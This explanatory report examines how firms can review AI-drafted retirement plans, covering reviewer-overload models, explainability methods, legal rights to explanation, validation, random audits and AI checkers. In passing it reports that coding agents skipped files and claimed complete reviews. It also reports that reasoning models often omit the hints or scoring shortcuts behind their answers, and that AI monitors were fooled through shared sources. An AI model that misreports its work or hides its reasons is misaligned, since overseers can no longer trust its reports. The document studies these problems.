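|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 95% | 2.5 | 108 |
| 5 | 69 | 90% | 5 | 102 |
| 40 | 9 | 26% | 37 | 232 |

At forty files a day instead of four, the reviewer is ten times as productive by the usual measure but lets through about 150 times as many errors per day. The firm might not notice. Because there are more errors to find, the reviewer finds one about every two days instead of roughly once a week. A manager who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the busier reviewer was doing better. Naito similarly argues that institutions in general learn only from the errors they detect.

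Checking each of the forty files for the best length of time would take nearly eight reviewers. Nine minutes per file would be the best length only if about 0.7% of files contained errors, instead of 5%.

Under the model, if a better agent cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, the best checking time would fall from 69 minutes to about 20, but 5 errors in every 1,000 files would still escape. The reviewer would use the whole improvement to work faster. Fewer errors escape only if the error rate falls below *q*†, the stakes rise, or each error becomes quicker to find or cheaper to repair.

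The result also depends on who bears the loss from an escaped error. Lijo counts the whole loss, whoever bears it, but a firm may count just its own share. Suppose the client absorbs nine-tenths of the 6,000 minutes, so the firm counts 600. Then *q*† rises to 5.6%, above the error rate, and the firm's best choice for itself is not to check at all. Ghetti and colleagues point out that clients bear the losses on bad investments, so this is a realistic worry unless regulators or courts make the firm pay.

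Reviewers can also misjudge how often the agent is wrong. One who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 5% will stop after 20 minutes, which saves about 48 minutes of checking per file but lets five times as many errors escape. The total loss, counting both checking time and missed errors, rises by about 72 minutes per file. Overestimating the rate by a factor of five adds less, about 24 minutes. Lijo found that an AI reviewer also checked less and missed more when told that a draft's author was more reliable than it was, but has no data on people.

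A firm can't safely assume that its agent is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*†, it needs to check about 3/*q*† files in a row thoroughly and find no errors. In this example that is roughly 590 files, all of the same kind.

### What the model assumes

The model allows at most one important error per file and assumes that repairs always work and that reviewers never raise false alarms. The reviewer chooses in advance the checking time that minimises the total cost, and keeps to it. Real advisers rarely know *q*, κ or *c*, and their employers may decide how many files they see. The model also treats the last file of the day like the first, although field data show that fatigue and complexity matter.

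The exact formula depends on the detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic rule failed and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. The conclusion about misplaced trust still held, because under any curve a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks longer or catches more errors than one who estimates it correctly.

The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find every error. For financial plans, this is its most doubtful assumption, and it makes the model overstate how well human review works. An adviser would eventually find the $45,000 transfer, but not a missing inflation adjustment if the program hides its assumptions. If a fifth of all errors were of this kind, the reviewer with four files a day would find about 76% of errors instead of 95%, and more time would barely help.

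It can also be too harsh. Asking the couple whether they really spend $80,000 a year takes a minute and could expose the transfer. An adviser who knows which questions to ask isn't searching the file at random, so the 26% figure illustrates how time pressure works but isn't an estimate of how advisers perform.

### Does anyone need to inspect 36 million values?

Defenders of AI-drafted plans reply that nobody needs to inspect 36 million simulated values if the code and the assumptions are sound, just as nobody checks every multiplication in a spreadsheet.

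This reply is right about fixed calculations, which a firm can test once for all its clients, and it refutes the crudest version of the overload argument. The adviser never sees the 36 million values, so they take none of the adviser's attention. The demand on attention depends on how many separate choices someone has to judge for each client, such as which transactions count as spending, which accounts to include and how much risk the couple can bear, and testing the simulation program does not check any of these choices.

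The critics therefore have a stronger case about 40 clients than about 36 million values.

### Software review at double the volume

Software companies have already had a sudden rise in AI-drafted work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from an average of 21 a month to 44. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

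Human review, however, changed much as the critics would predict. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

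*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a related pattern in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from the most heavily automated contributors. The review rate for that second group was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation explains at most part of the gap. For AI-written changes in general, the gap disappears after adjusting for differences between contributors.

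The company's experience supports the claim that careful human review doesn't grow with volume, but not the further claim that quality must then collapse. One possible reason no collapse appeared is that automated reviewers took over, since their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Another is that human reviewers had never caught many of the errors that lead to a reversal. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

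The reassurance is even weaker for retirement plans. A serious software bug often shows up within days because something stops working, and the developer can undo the change. A plan without an inflation adjustment would look healthy for years, and by the time the couple noticed the shortfall, they couldn't undo their retirement. A firm that doubled the number of plans it produced could therefore let through many more errors and still report no rise in corrections for a decade.

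### Fewer files or faster checks

An advisory firm can also control its caseload by capping the number of plans per day. Naito limits the argument about compounding work to places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and courts, and excludes organisations that decide how much work to take on. But many advisory firms buy planning agents to serve more clients with the same staff, and a strict cap would give up much of that saving. An online lender is closer to a patent office, because applications arrive whether or not it has enough loan officers.

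The alternative is to make errors quicker to find. A screen that matched transfers between the couple's accounts would show the missing $45,000 in seconds. In Lijo's model, a reviewer finds 26% of errors in nine minutes when κ is 30 minutes, and 59% when κ is 10 minutes. Even with the lower κ, the reviewer with forty files would miss about two errors in five.

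## The case for disclosing how the model works

A screen that matches transfers discloses a small part of how the model works, because it shows the adviser where the $80,000 spending figure came from. Supporters of disclosure want firms to do the same for the rest of the model. If the couple's draft plan included the line "withdrawals stay at $80,000 in every year", the adviser would have a fair chance of spotting the missing inflation adjustment within a minute. In the terms of Lijo's model, disclosure can turn an error with an infinite κ into one with a small κ.

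### What a percentage can hide

In *Robo-Advising*, Bianchi and Brière (2021) argue for automated investment services that can explain their recommendations to users. They cite a comparison of 53 such services in the United States and Germany. For an investor with a "moderate" risk profile, the services recommended putting an average of 56% in shares, but the recommendations ranged from 14% to 100%. The allocation depended mainly on the provider's expertise, measured by the share of its funds in each type of asset. A client who received only the final percentage couldn't tell whether it reflected their answers, an honest view about future returns or the provider's product range.

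Bianchi and Brière also describe criticism of Schwab's automated service, which put an unusually large share of clients' money into cash. Schwab's own bank held that cash and profited by charging borrowers more interest than it paid clients. To spot this conflict, an adviser would need to know who earns money from the recommendation, which a complete list of model weights might not show.

A model can also ignore information that matters. *On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems* (Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul, 2024) cites an analysis of 243,000 portfolios recommended by 16 German services. The services tailored their advice only to a limited extent and largely ignored relevant facts, including wealth outside the portfolio. A list of the data used would let the invented couple's adviser see that a plan had left out their house.

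Bianchi and Brière argue that an accountable procedure is one of the main promises of robo-advice, and that a firm puts that promise at risk when it adopts an opaque model. They worry most about clients with little financial knowledge, whom complex products have tended to harm more than others. They would rather have the firm disclose which economic conditions could make the algorithm perform badly than give clients every detail of the portfolio optimisation. They see little use in that much detail, and they warn about information overload.

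This is sensible, but it works only for weaknesses the firm has noticed. A firm that forgot about inflation wouldn't list high inflation as a danger to the plan. A plain list of assumptions is more useful here, because an outsider can see what is missing from it.

### What supervisors and professional bodies want

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, argues that financial supervisors are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. A firm that can't explain or reproduce a result can't assess it critically, so an insurer, for example, could underprice risks without noticing.

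Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk management guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Most didn't mention explainability by name, but many of their provisions depended on it. Under the American guidance, staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results don't seem to make sense, which is close to a reviewer's job. The UAE's central bank went further and treated a purchased model as unfit for purpose if the firm didn't fully understand it.

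Many firms would fail that test. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. An advisory firm that buys a planning agent is in the same position, and its adviser can't tell the client what the vendor hasn't told the firm.

The CFA Institute is a professional body for investment managers and analysts. Its report *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) identifies six groups who need explanations. Among them, compliance officers need documents they can trace, risk managers need stress tests, portfolio managers need explanations they can absorb quickly, and clients need simple reasons they can act on. The report also warns that people may accept an explanation as uncritically as they accept a recommendation. One alternative it discusses is "evaluative AI", in which the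 system presents evidence for and against several options and the professional chooses. The couple's adviser would then see the arguments for and against three withdrawal strategies instead of one strategy with an 86% next to it.

Firms also have a commercial reason to care about explainability. In a 2024 CFA Institute survey, investment professionals named lack of explainability as the second most common barrier to adopting AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable*.

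### Six things a firm can disclose

The reviewer has to check the inputs, check the calculation and judge suitability, and no single disclosure serves all three tasks well. The entries below show what each kind of disclosure might contain for the invented couple.

| Disclosure | Example | Task it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Withdrawals stay at $80,000 for thirty years | Calculation |
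| Data list | Spending of $80,000 a year, estimated from three years of transactions in these accounts | Inputs |
| Attributions | Age lowered the recommended share in stocks by 13 points | Calculation |
| Decision rules | Draw on the taxable account first, then on the retirement accounts | Calculation |
| Counterfactuals | With spending of $65,000, the probability of success would be 95% instead of 86% | Suitability |
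| Written reasoning | "I treated the $45,000 payment as spending because it left the bank account" | Inputs |

Documentation describes the model in general, so a technical team needs to read it only once per version, but a list of the data the agent used has to be specific to the client. A general statement that the agent uses bank transactions wouldn't expose the misrecorded transfer, but a list of the largest payments it counted as spending probably would. The list can also help a reviewer judge suitability by showing what information the agent never received, such as the half-promised deposit for the daughter.

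Decision rules are most useful when they are the whole model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of if-then questions that a person can follow. The CFA Institute contrasts such models, which are readable by design, with complex ones that need a separate technique to produce an explanation afterwards. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at a time, so a reviewer could inspect any part of a tree with 400 branches but could hardly read it all in ten minutes.

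A counterfactual identifies a small change to the input data that would have changed the output. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage if their debts had been 15% lower. A counterfactual gives the couple a choice to discuss instead of an abstract probability, because they know whether they could live on $65,000 a year. It also helps the adviser decide which inputs to verify, since a figure that could move the result by nine points is worth confirming by phone.

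A lender usually has several counterfactuals to choose from. Lower debt might have secured the mortgage, but so might a higher income or a larger deposit, and an applicant told only about the debt may not realise there were other ways to qualify. A counterfactual also describes how the model would respond, which isn't always good financial guidance. An applicant who followed it could get a loan they can't afford.

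Giving the adviser all six for every client would recreate the overload critics describe. It makes more sense to give the documentation to the people who test the program, and give the adviser a page with the main assumptions, the largest inputs and one or two counterfactuals.

### How Shapley attributions work

A feature is one item of input data that a model uses, such as age or income, and an attribution is a number that measures how much that feature changed the model's output in a given case. Many firms calculate attributions with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

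Suppose a model uses a client's age and income to recommend what share of a portfolio to hold in stocks. Without either feature, its baseline recommendation is 50%, the average for the firm's clients.

| Features supplied | Recommended share in stocks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Age only | 40% |
| Income only | 60% |
| Age and income | 44% |

The effect of age depends on whether the income figure is already there. Adding age first lowers the share from 50% to 40%, a change of −10 points. Adding it after income lowers the share from 60% to 44%, a change of −16. The Shapley attribution is the average over both orders:

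age = (−10 − 16) / 2 = −13 points

Income raises the share by 10 points if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second:

income = (10 + 4) / 2 = +7 points

Together they sum to −6 points, exactly the difference between the baseline of 50% and the recommendation of 44%.

With more features, the method averages the effect of each one over every possible order:

attribution of a feature = average of (output with the feature and those before it − output with only those before it)

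Ten features have about 3.6 million possible orders. Software can reduce the work by evaluating each of the 1,024 combinations of features once, but 30 features have more than a billion combinations. Programs therefore usually estimate the average from a sample or take advantage of the structure of a particular kind of model.

Attributions are useful for exposing an influence that shouldn't be there. If the client's postcode had received −13 points, the adviser would have good reason to question the model, especially because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity or social class.

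Attributions are much less useful for checking the income figure. Suppose the client earns $60,000 but the file shows $90,000. The +7 correctly describes the effect of $90,000 on the model and would not look odd to the adviser. Attributions also don't reliably show which inputs are worth checking. If the file showed an average income, the attribution might be close to zero, although the client's true income could change the recommendation a great deal. A counterfactual would show how much the recommendation depends on income.

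The attributions also don't show whether 44% suits the client. If the model had recommended 94%, they would have added up just as neatly, to +44. If stocks fell by half and everything else held its value, a client with $500,000 and 44% in stocks would lose $110,000. The adviser has to find out whether this client could bear such a loss without selling, which the −13 and +7 don't show.

### Is the explanation true of the model?

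An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Faithfulness is hard to establish because different methods can give different attributions for the same model and client, as the four results above show.

| Method | Age | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature alone to the baseline | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Remove each feature from the full model | −16 | +4 | −12 |
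| Shapley | −13 | +7 | −6 |

Income matters as much as age under the first method and a quarter as much under the second. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but each method measures something different, and an adviser who received only one row would not know the others existed.

Shapley attributions add up to the actual difference, but they depend on the baseline. If the firm compared this client only with people close to retirement, whose average recommendation might be 38%, the attributions would sum to +6 instead of −6, and the same 44% would look bold instead of cautious. The firm must also decide what "age only" means for a model that can't run without an income figure. It could insert the average income, or average the model's results over the incomes of many other clients, and these choices can produce different attributions.

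Another common technique, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many small changes to the client's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simpler model to the results. The explanation describes the simpler model, which may not match the original. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that methods like LIME and SHAP can be unfaithful to the model, and that tiny changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations. They add that a misleading explanation can look plausible and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

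A firm can avoid most of this by using a model that people can read directly. In guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, international insurance supervisors suggest considering a simpler model when the stakes are high or the explanation tools are weak. The couple's simulation doesn't need attributions because it is a fixed program whose code a technical reader can inspect. The faithfulness problem mainly affects statistical models with many weights and the language models that now run the simulations.

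### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its steps before it answers, and the result looks much like the notes an adviser would keep on file. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that the model may have reached its conclusion in some other way.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question and then sees it again with a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that reasoning models such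 as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Those models are now old, but training can still make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that the share of scoring shortcuts a model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in a small training run that put pressure on its written reasoning.

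*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair, since every explanation leaves something out, and an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. But the omitted information may be the important part for a reviewer. If an agent recommended a fund because a provider's marketing document was among its files, the adviser would want to know, even if the stated reasons were sound.

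Other tests examine whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, remove steps or insert an error. If the answer stays the same after they corrupt a crucial step, the written steps probably didn't produce it. The paper's review of earlier work concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models but far from perfect.

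For a planning agent, a log is safer evidence than the language model's own account of what the agent did. The surrounding software can record which calculation program the agent ran and which numbers it entered, regardless of what the model wrote about them. The log for the couple would show that the agent entered $80,000 into the simulation and that this figure included the $45,000 payment. It wouldn't show why the agent made that mistake, but the adviser can correct the figure without knowing the reason.

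### The legal right to an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice clarified what this right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too poorly, and she asked how the assessment worked. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the earlier SCHUFA judgment had left open how much a company must provide.

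Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this explanation was wrong. The information she received suggested very good credit, while the profiling the phone company relied on treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

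The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. A separate part of Article 15 covers the right to check that the data are correct.

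This partly addresses both worries about explanations. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that doesn't match the model, and requiring brevity limits overload. But a short explanation is harder to verify. The woman, or someone helping her, could have used the expert's list to recalculate the score, whereas she can't test a single counterfactual without access to the model.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets excused it from providing more information. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims trade-secret protection must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the person may see. Officials can therefore check an explanation against the real model even if the person never sees the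 formula. That may be the most valuable part of the judgment, provided the authority has staff who can understand the information.

### Why the couple have a weaker right

Lawmakers have mostly granted explanations to people who were turned down. The right in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies to decisions that Article 22 covers, so the couple's plan will usually fall outside it. The AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to people seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, which covers credit assessment but not investment advice. The CFA Institute notes that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit.

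As Vilone and colleagues explain, MiFID II requires investment firms in the EU to give each retail client a statement of how the advice suits them. The statement must address the client's objectives, time horizon, knowledge, attitude to risk, ability to bear losses and sustainability preferences. Under ESMA's guidelines, firms should also tell clients of an automated service how far humans are involved, how the clients' answers affect the recommendation and which sources of information the service used.

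These duties address suitability well, and the last one could help the couple notice a missing account. But a firm could comply with all of them without mentioning that the withdrawals ignore inflation. They also inform the client, not the reviewer. An advisory firm that wants the vendor's assumptions, test results and logs generally has to negotiate for them in the contract, ideally before it buys the software.

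### Giving up accuracy for an explanation

The main drawback of requiring explanations is that a firm may have to reject a more accurate model because nobody can explain it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers should have to justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms a simple one. They would also let firms use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it performs clearly and significantly better, subject to frequent testing, human oversight and a way to stop using it quickly. They also cite the view of Canadian supervisors and researchers that complex models don't always predict better, so this trade-off doesn't always arise.

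A lender could qualify for this exception within a few years, but the vendor of a retirement-planning agent would need decades of results. Until then, the vendor can't use superior results to justify hiding its assumptions. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for retirement advice than for loans, even though the law currently favours borrowers.

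## The case for testing results and automating checks

The couple's firm can test its planning agent on bank records with known answers and find out this week whether it counts transfers as spending, though nobody will know for decades whether the couple's money lasted. Supporters of testing would rather rely on measurements like this than on an adviser's reading of each draft. They want the firm to measure how often its whole process, including the people, produces a wrong recommendation. They would have software do every check it can and have people examine the cases where their attention is most likely to change the result.

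A test works even if nobody understands the model and the adviser is tired. If the firm worked out the correct withdrawals for one test client by hand and compared them with the model's, it would expose the missing inflation adjustment.

### Testing before the first client

To validate an agent before using it, a firm collects cases with known answers, sets a performance target and decides which outputs a person will review. It then tests this setup on new cases without changing it, because a setup tuned to one set of cases nearly always performs better on that set than on the next.

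Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied this procedure to 16 AI systems that audit hospital records. Each system answered the same 750 questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence level below which a clinician would take over, and tested that cut-off on the other half. They calculated the accuracy of the combined system as:

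overall accuracy = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

With a target of 76%, Claude Sonnet 5 needed clinicians to review 29.6% of cases. About 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, and the researchers assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on its own (72.8% against 72.5%) but needed review of 39.2% of cases, because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. A firm that compared only the models' accuracy would miss that GPT-5.4 requires about a third more staff time for review. The comparison is rough because a system that uses only a few confidence levels can overshoot the target and send too many cases to review.

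Another system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% on the fresh cases with only 10.9% of them reviewed. It still failed because, with 375 test cases, its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate error limits for amounts, plus and minus signs, dates and account identities. A program that reads nearly every character correctly but sometimes records a withdrawal as a deposit would fail. Lonkar would first run the system without anyone using its output, then let people use it with checks, and only later let it handle low-risk cases alone. A change to the model, the prompt or the cut-off would require a new test, which is a serious burden if a vendor updates its language model several times a year. The paper is theoretical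 and contains no performance data.

### Automated checks and evidence files

Many checks need no judgement. For example, each balance on a bank statement should equal the previous balance plus deposits minus withdrawals, and money that leaves one of the couple's accounts may turn up in another. If a check fails, the program should hold the plan until someone looks at it. Lonkar warns that a failed check shows only that two figures disagree. The source document may be wrong, and figures can add up by coincidence after a misreading.

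When a person does review a plan, an evidence file can make the check much shorter. It links each important figure to its source, so the reviewer can compare the figure with the original record instead of trusting the agent's account of it. For the couple's spending, the file might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure in the plan | Spending of $80,000 a year |
| Largest payment behind it | $45,000, joint account statement, page 3, line 12 |
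| Agent's classification | Spending |
| Automated check | Failed: the brokerage account received $45,000 the next day |
| Decision needed | Reclassify as a transfer? Spending would fall to $65,000 |

The failed check is the most valuable entry, and agents often ignore such evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs in which teams of AI agents attempted long tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents that did respond never fully removed the mistaken belief. An agent might change its next step, for example, and then repeat the error in another form. An AI annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results suggest that a program should collect contradictions and show them to a person.

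### Which plans go to a person

Lonkar derives a rule for deciding whether a case deserves review. Accepting a plan unread costs the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. Reviewing it costs the reviewer's time, plus the loss from any error that survives. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

chance of error > chance of error after review + (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a review takes 30 minutes and leaves 1% of plans wrong. If an error would take 6,000 minutes to fix, review saves time on average when the agent's chance of error exceeds 1.5%. If an error would take only 300 minutes to fix, the threshold is 11%. A firm should therefore send an irreversible decision, such as giving up a pension guarantee, to a person even when the agent is very likely to be right.

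The rule may select more plans than the staff can review, so Lonkar adds a limit in reviewer-hours. If no cut-off meets both the error limit and the hours available, the system doesn't qualify to run unattended. The firm must not relax the error limit after seeing the results.

To apply any of this, a firm needs to know how well its reviewers perform. Lonkar recommends recording how long reviews take, how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, how often they introduce errors into correct ones, how often two reviewers agree, and how many cases remain unresolved. The cost of a finished document should include review and repeated attempts, because a program with a low price may cost more overall if its output needs a lot of checking.

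These measurements matter because the human success rate in such systems is often a guess. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the 90% success rate for clinicians, and under that assumption no arrangement could exceed 90% overall. They also calculated the clinician success rate each system would need to meet the 76% target. It was 68% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna, only one percentage point below the assumed rate.

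Selective review also has to catch more errors than a quick look at everything. The invented reviewer, who has nine minutes for each of forty files a day, sees 10,000 plans over 250 working days, of which 500 are wrong, and finds about 130 of the errors. In the same hours, the reviewer could audit 300 random plans for 90 minutes each and examine 900 selected plans for 70 minutes each, finding about 90% of the errors in the selected group. This catches more errors overall only if the 900 plans include at least 130 of the 500 wrong ones. A random selection would include 45, so the selection method has to be nearly three times better than chance.

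The agent's own confidence may not be a good enough guide to which cases need human review. In the hospital study, the half of the cases about which Claude Sonnet 5 was least confident contained about 70% of its errors, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4 and the 50% expected by chance. Much of the selection would probably have to be based on failed checks, unusual income and large irreversible steps.

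### Confident mistakes and random audits

An agent that misreads a transfer may still report complete confidence in its answer. Some of the Gemini models in the hospital study reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence cut-off could separate the good answers from the bad within that group. A firm that reviewed only low-confidence answers would never see these mistakes, and the agent's confident answers would look fine in the firm's records.

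Random audits address this. The firm selects plans at random, including plans that skipped review, and has someone check each one thoroughly. Random selection is essential because auditors who choose suspicious files may find more errors, but they can't estimate how common errors are among the rest.

Suppose 300 random audits find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean files in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore make this result unlikely, and the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, for *n* clean files:

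highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Rare errors need far larger samples. The table assumes that every audited file is clean and that each audit takes 90 minutes.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean files needed | Hours of auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 450 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 4,500 |
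| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 45,000 |

If one plan in 1,000 would ruin a client, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such plan. A firm that produces 1,000 plans a year would need to audit every one for three years to rule out that rate, and by then it would probably be using a different agent. Testers therefore have to search for such errors by inventing clients with complications such as foreign pensions or missing statements. Programs can also block some disastrous plans automatically, such as one that withdraws more than the account holds.

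The result applies only to the types of case in the sample. If 20 of the 300 clients own businesses, those 20 clean files show only that the error rate for business owners is below about 14%. Similar files also provide less information than the same number of independent files. Lonkar notes that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent can seriously understate the uncertainty, and the same surely applies to 300 clients of one bank.

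Auditors also miss errors, as Lijo acknowledges. If they find 80% of errors, 300 clean files rule out error rates above about 1.25%, instead of 1%. If nobody on the audit team thinks to ask about inflation, no number of clean files can rule out mistakes about it. A firm can estimate the detection rate by planting errors, but it can only plant the kinds of errors it has thought of.

### A second AI as the checker

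An AI reviewer could examine every plan at little cost, which would seem to remove the shortage of attention. Lijo tested one in an experiment published in October 2026. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, drawn from their quarterly filings. It could look up each of the nine figures in the filings. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

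Lijo planted one wrong figure in 12 of 40 drafts, an error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every draft and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure reached the client in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%). The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the difference between the two conditions came entirely from lookups it didn't make.

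Telling the AI reviewer to treat the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the stated 3% error rate unverified and then checked nothing. In a sense it was following instructions, because a full check wouldn't have been worthwhile if the rate had really been 3%. The false number caused the problem, so a firm would do better to withhold such numbers or require a full check. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection. The experiment tested only one reviewer model and no human reviewers, and all the errors were planted.

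It also supports testing. The AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. At those stakes, a firm could have dropped the review based on that count.

Other research gives reasons to test whether an AI reviewer did the work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In another study they cite, agents flagged an explicit error message from a faulty tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An AI reviewer might therefore miss an incorrect spending figure of $80,000 a year, because that amount is plausible.

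Two AIs may also make the same mistake. The relevant figure is:

share of errors both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, 8% get past both, so the second check catches only another 2% of all errors.

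Evidence suggests that AI models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. Ten weaker models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more accurate, so better models won't solve this by themselves.

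Sending uncertain cases to a second model doesn't help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paired two cheap classifiers with larger language models. On the classifiers' most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% and 86.5% of the time, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. Passing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model saved a lot of money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

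Defenders of AI checking can respond by giving the second checker different evidence. If both models read the same summary of the couple's transactions, both will rely on the misrecorded transfer. A program that compares the original statements will find the error, however similar the models are. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source they shared. Requiring approval from independent sources was as safe as the best rule for counting the monitors' votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. A firm should also choose a second checker by how well it catches the errors the first one misses, since two checkers with high overall accuracy can still miss exactly the same errors.

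### Results that arrive late

Validation and audits show whether a plan was correct when the firm issued it. Outcome monitoring tracks what happened afterwards, but critics reasonably say that a firm can't validate a thirty-year plan by waiting for the result.

Some parts of the result can be checked much sooner. The plan assumes that the couple spend $80,000 a year. If they spend $65,000 in the first year, the gap is large enough for someone to ask why and find the misrecorded transfer after one year instead of thirty. A firm can compare estimated and actual spending for every client. If actual spending is consistently below the agent's estimates, the agent is probably misclassifying something. The portfolio's value after a year is a far less useful check, because market movements can easily outweigh any mistake in the plan.

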